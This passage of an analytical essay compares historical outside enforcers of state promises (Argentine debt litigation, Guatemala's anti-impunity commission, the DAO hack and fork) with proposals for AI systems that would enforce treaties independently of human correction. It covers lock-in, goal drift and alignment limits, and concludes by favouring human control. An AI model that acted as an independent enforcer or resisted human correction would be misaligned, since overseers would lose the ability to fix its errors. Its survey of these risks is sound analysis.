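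Even so, the court could not make Argentina pay NML. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner refused to settle, but Mauricio Macri, who replaced her in December 2015, wanted to borrow abroad again. In February 2016 his government agreed to pay the four largest holdouts $4.65 billion, about 75 percent of their full claims, and in April the court lifted its order. NML received about $2.3 billion on bonds with a face value of about $617 million, which it had bought for far less. Other governments soon began to reword the equal-rank clause in new bonds so that no court could read it this way again.

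### Guatemala's invited investigators

In Guatemala, an outside enforcer operated with the state's permission. In 2006 the government asked the United Nations to help it investigate criminal networks inside the state, and in 2007 congress approved the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala. Foreign donors paid for the commission, which had its own investigators and a foreign head. But it had to work with Guatemalan prosecutors to bring cases before Guatemalan judges, and its mandate expired every two years unless the government asked for an extension.

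In 2015 the commission and the prosecutors exposed a customs fraud that led to the resignation and arrest of President Otto Pérez Molina. Jimmy Morales, a television comedian, won the next election on the slogan "neither corrupt nor a thief" and at first supported the commission. In August 2017 the commission asked for his immunity to be lifted so that prosecutors could investigate his campaign's finances. Two days later he ordered its head, Iván Velásquez, to leave the country.

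Guatemala's Constitutional Court blocked that order. A year later Morales announced he would not renew the mandate and barred Velásquez from returning from a trip abroad. In January 2019 the government gave the commission 24 hours to leave. The court also suspended this decision, but the foreign staff had already gone, and the mandate expired that September. Several Guatemalan prosecutors and judges who had worked on the commission's cases later fled the country, and others went to jail.

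### What the independent enforcers had in common

| Enforcer | Information | Personnel | Money | Legal recognition | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman debt administration | Its own accounts | Mostly Ottoman staff | Taxes it collected | Ottoman decree, with European support | Ottoman soldiers, and fear of European ones |
| American customs officials in the Dominican Republic | Their own records | American managers, Dominican guards | Customs duties | Agreement with the Dominican government | US Navy and local guards |
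| British colonial rule | Colonial officials | British officials, mostly local staff | Local taxes | British law | British and local troops |
| New York courts | Payments through banks | None needed in Argentina | American | American law | American authority over banks |
| Guatemalan commission | Its own investigators and Guatemalan records | Foreign investigators, Guatemalan prosecutors | Foreign donors | Agreement with Guatemala | Guatemalan police |

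Enforcement seems to have been more reliable where it depended less on the bound state's cooperation. Ottoman creditors kept receiving their money through wars and a revolution, and New York's courts held out against a hostile Argentine government for years. In Guatemala, by contrast, one president's hostility was enough to end enforcement. These are only a few conspicuous cases, and "reliable" here mostly means that lenders got paid. The American officials in Peru and elsewhere were much less successful at changing how a government worked.

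The more independent enforcers also tended to serve themselves or their backers. The Ottoman council helped railway companies, Roosevelt wanted to keep Germany out of the Caribbean, and NML made a very large profit. Perhaps this is because enforcing a promise against a state's wishes is expensive, so few outsiders will do it unless they gain something. The Guatemalan commission's donors had less to gain and did little to stop its removal.

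Ottoman, Dominican and colonial enforcement ended when the enforcer's power declined or its priorities changed, often decades after the bound population had begun to resent it. In Argentina, by contrast, the court's power was intact, and the case ended because a new government wanted to borrow.

### Code that nobody was supposed to overrule

Some people have tried to remove the enforcer and let software carry out a promise. The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum, a digital ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. It had no managers, and under its published terms its code prevailed over any description of it in words.

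On 17 June an attacker found a mistake in the order of the code's steps. When members withdrew money, the program sent the ether before reducing their balance. Someone entitled to 100 could therefore withdraw 100, then request it again before the balance dropped to zero. By repeating this, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. Some people argued that this was not theft because the code had allowed every withdrawal.

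No court or government order could move the money back on the ledger. But the ledger is whatever record the people running the computers agree to use. On 20 July most of them installed new software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could claim refunds. They had time because the code prevented the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. If the attacker had already passed it to other people, undoing the withdrawals would have been much harder and would have hurt innocent buyers.

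The users had no formal right to overrule the code, just as Hobbes's subjects had none to overrule their ruler, but the code could not run without the users' computers. In an informal vote beforehand, with votes weighted by ether held, about 87 percent favored the change, but the voters held only around 5 percent of all ether. A minority refused to install the new software and kept running the original ledger, on which the attacker still had the money, under the name Ethereum Classic.

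## Argument by analogy: what the record predicts for superintelligent enforcement

The DAO's code could not stop people from changing the software on their own computers. Several writers on AI have described enforcers that would control their own computers, staff and weapons. Nobody has built one, so any prediction has to rest on analogy. This section covers what allowed governments to leave past commitments, and whether those conditions would still exist under such an enforcer.

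### The proposals

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that such an enforcer is possible. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument doesn't require superintelligence, because an institution could run huge numbers of copies of a human-level AI. They argue that AGI would let people store a detailed set of goals without error and build institutions that pursue those goals faithfully. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable.

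An institution with an even chance of lasting a million years would be far more durable than anything in the historical record. Its yearly risk of failure could be only about 1 in 1.4 million, while the chance that a given country leaves a given international organization is about 1 in 2,500 a year. Finnveden and colleagues think AI could achieve this durability by keeping copies in many places, correcting copying errors and regularly checking working systems against the original.

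*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill published by Forethought, describes how AGI could enforce a constitution or a treaty. The rulers of a dominant state write a constitution and train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. They let the AGI run the country, or they build all military and police AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the constitution's meaning is unclear. These systems also watch for attempts to build disloyal ones. The rulers store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original to check that later versions have kept the same goals. Two countries could enforce a treaty similarly if each could verify that the other's military and police AI would follow it. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some such treaties, though not necessarily permanent ones.

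Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why rival powers might want an enforcer. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning a race that leaves the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If both care about the order of magnitude of their share, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the resources would give each of them 5,000.

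The problem is time inconsistency. On these numbers, a country prefers the even split until its chance of winning passes about 92 percent, after which it does better by breaking the agreement. A country that simply wanted as many units as possible would break it at any chance above 50 percent.

Forethought suggests two ways to hold the leading country to its promise. A country could install AI systems that would damage it if it broke the agreement, and let the other side inspect them. Or the two sides could jointly build an impartial military, controlled by AI systems that enforce the terms. The author is more hopeful than not, but fairly unsure, that an agreement with such high stakes is possible.

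### What has to be true first

These proposals all require solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because it could use slow and expensive methods without losing to faster rivals. They are less certain of this step than of the others.

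Present models fall well short of what enforcement would require. On 29 November, the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister about the risks. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the institute said that there is no known method for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. This is a strong reason not to give any existing system this job, though it doesn't refute a claim about what patient builders might eventually achieve.

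A currency peg is easy to check, but the parties would also have to verify a superintelligent enforcer's motives. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts they could do this if advanced AI comes from current training methods, because such systems may be as opaque as brains. Researchers still mostly cannot explain the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons, even with a map of its neural connections. A far more powerful arbitrator might be able to judge whether other AI systems were sincere, but the agreements it made possible would have to be worth more than it cost to run.

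Finally, the enforcer needs more power than anybody who might resist it. People have to give it that power, and until they finish, any of them can back out or try to take control of it. They may also end up with several AI systems with different aims. Leskelä points out that if none had a decisive advantage, their relations could resemble those between countries today, with no authority above them to enforce agreements. A government that disliked one enforcer could then look to another for protection.

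### Which routes out would remain

Suppose all of this works, and the enforcer supplies its own information, personnel, money and force.

An independent enforcer would let a state leave only if its instructions required it to. An exit clause like the EU's Article 50, which lets a state leave by giving formal notice, could therefore work as well as it did for Britain. Without such a clause, a state would have no lawful way to leave and probably couldn't break away unlawfully either, whereas governments today can usually walk out of a treaty and accept the consequences.

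Turkish nationalists took over the Ottoman debt administration's revenues by giving orders to its local staff. Finnveden and colleagues expect loyal AI staff to rule out rebellions that depend on a regime's own soldiers and officials. A large enough advantage in force would rule out the rest. But officials sometimes disobey their government to protect a commitment, as Polish judges did when they applied EU law against its wishes. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that would follow a state's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. These agents would strengthen the treaty, but the state could presumably still leave by replacing them.

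A state can't disable an enforcer by withholding money if the enforcer has its own income. Even then, an AI enforcer would need electricity, computer chips and repairs, and people could cut these off as long as they ran the power stations and chip factories.

Under a superintelligent enforcer, national judges would lose their say over what the commitment means. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the original AI judge and restarting it whenever a hard case arises. Several copies could hear the facts in different orders and then compare their conclusions. That procedure might have avoided the split between the tribunals that judged Argentina's emergency law, but it wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the treaty. Someone would also have to tell the restarted judge how the world had changed over the decades it missed, and that person may influence the result.

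**Parallel arrangements.** Argentine provinces issued their own money because the convertibility law restricted only the central bank. An AI enforcer with a narrow task would leave similar gaps, and closing them all could require watching everybody. In 2022, about $10 an hour rented computing power that Finnveden and colleagues think probably matches or exceeds a human brain's. At that price, watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years of similar declines would reduce the annual cost to between $300 and $15,000. Finnveden and colleagues expect that much less surveillance would be enough, mainly of weapons and rival institutions. Smaller evasions might survive such limited surveillance.

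**Market attack.** An AI enforcer might defend a currency peg however much it hurt, and speculators who knew this would be less likely to attack. But it could still run out of reserves. Sweden briefly raised interest rates to 500 percent in 1992, and an AI enforcer might hold rates that high long after a government would have given up, which would hurt borrowers.

Outside enforcement can end when the enforcer's leadership or priorities change. American control of Dominican customs ended after the United States changed its priorities. An AI enforcer would not face elections or grow old, though aging may matter less than people think. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age. A greater danger is that an AI system's goals may shift as it learns. Resetting it to an earlier version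 could prevent this, but then anyone who could alter that version would control the enforcer. A state might escape its commitment by gaining that control.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Closing these routes might also remove a reason for the enforcer to treat people well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them to pay taxes, work, and serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI systems take over these roles, elections may continue, but a government will lose much less by ignoring what voters want. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, because countries and companies that keep people in these roles may fall behind those that don't.

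The closest existing examples are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, concludes that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their reasons to care about citizens' needs. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could repeal the tax, which is the problem Hobbes raised. The oil comparison is imperfect. Norway has remained a responsive democracy despite its oil wealth, probably helped by institutions that were strong before it found oil. And even the least responsive oil state still needs human soldiers, which a state with superintelligent enforcement might not.

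An AI enforcer designed to care about people would serve them whether or not it needed them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because competition between companies and states can still marginalize people. That objection is weaker against a single dominant enforcer, which would have no serious competitors. But getting an enforcer's goals right at the start matters more when it has fewer competitors.

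### Before and after independence

As long as an AI enforcer depends on people, it will probably have much the same problems as earlier enforcers. Countries that expect to fall behind will probably want the agreement more than the leading country does, just as distrusted governments have had the most to gain from borrowed credibility. Many arrangements will probably fail early, as currency pegs do. Breaches will probably often be quiet; a government might keep some computers or weapons outside the agreement, or repeatedly delay handing them over.

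The most dangerous time may be just before the enforcer becomes independent. In Krugman's 1979 model, investors sell the currency before the central bank's reserves run out because they gain nothing by waiting. A government with doubts about an AI enforcer similarly has to leave while it still can. If everybody knows exit will become impossible on 1 January, governments with doubts may leave in December. Others will foresee this and start preparing in November, so the agreement could collapse well before the deadline.

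But there may be no clear deadline for leaving. MacAskill describes leaders who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. If they had a 95 percent chance of getting through each stage, they would have about a 60 percent chance of completing ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years. A commitment with a 95 percent chance of surviving each year has the same chance of lasting ten years. So people might lose the ability to leave long before anyone had built a permanent enforcer.

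Once the enforcer is independent, open exits should become very rare. Other countries are likely to trust a nation's promise more than they trust any government's today, provided they know the enforcer's goals. Any failure would probably do more damage, because people would have arranged their lives around the commitment, as Argentines did when they borrowed in dollars. The Ottoman and New York cases also suggest that the enforcer would favor whoever designed or paid for it.

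The predictions for the earlier period are based on hundreds of treaties and currency pegs. Predictions for the later period are much less certain because they extrapolate from a few enforcers, all of which relied on human staff or human courts.

### Mistakes and safeguards

Leaving a commitment has sometimes corrected a mistake. Britain and Sweden left the gold standard before France did and recovered from the Depression sooner. Argentina's economy grew quickly after its peg collapsed, although the exit itself was very damaging. Zimbabwe's return to its own currency shows that exits can also make things worse. But if an AI enforcer had held these four countries to their promises, only Zimbabwe would clearly have benefited. This comparison is small and selective, but it suggests that the ability to leave is worth preserving in some form.

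A fixed term is the simplest safeguard. Forethought suggests that a first agreement cover only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commit the parties to renegotiate near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable the continent's resources would be. But the parties may race for a stronger bargaining position as the end approaches, and whoever is ahead can then demand better terms. Giavazzi and Pagano found a milder form of this problem in the European Monetary System, where governments had less reason to restrain inflation as a realignment came closer. A fixed term also helps only if the enforcer stops when the term ends, so its designers would have to make stopping one of its goals.

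The parties could also let a future AI model void the agreement if it finds that they seriously misjudged the terms, given what they could have known at the time. This could catch errors that nobody foresaw when setting the term. But the model would have to distinguish a real mistake from a losing party's regret, and a party that wanted to leave would have an incentive to present its regret as a mistake. The model would also need the power to act on its findings. The committee that reviewed the CMS award against Argentina found serious legal errors but lacked the power to overturn the award on those grounds.

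Capping what parties can commit would limit the damage from a bad agreement. Forethought gives the example of a rule that no individual may commit more than 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources, so even the worst agreement would leave them with 90 percent. This makes sense for private deals under a working legal system, but it is less reassuring for countries, because an enforcer strong enough to collect 10 percent from a great power might be strong enough to take the rest.

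Of these safeguards, a fixed term seems the best starting point because people can verify whether the enforcer has stopped, whereas a voiding rule relies on another AI system's judgment. Finnveden and colleagues also mention an institution that resists all change except through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting. This could prevent coups while still letting citizens change the rules. All these safeguards must be in place before the enforcer becomes independent. They also depend on the same alignment methods as the enforcer itself, so an enforcer with the wrong goals may not respect them.

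### The case for keeping humans in control

On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes four guardrails, the first of which is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This would rule out a fully independent enforcer, because a government could use its power to correct the AI's mistakes to escape its own commitments.

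This is the safer position for now, because so little about present models can be verified. Britain itself still has work to do on it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a power to stop as one of ten gaps in the regulation of AI.

Supporters of AI enforcement can reply that "human control" may mean control by a few people. MacAskill warns that a dictator with loyal AI systems could entrench his power indefinitely, and Finnveden and colleagues think that preventing this may itself require some lasting institutions. Human control also leaves promises between governments as breakable as they are now. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under his guardrails, independent experts would check AI developers, but there is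 no outside enforcer for the governments that sign.
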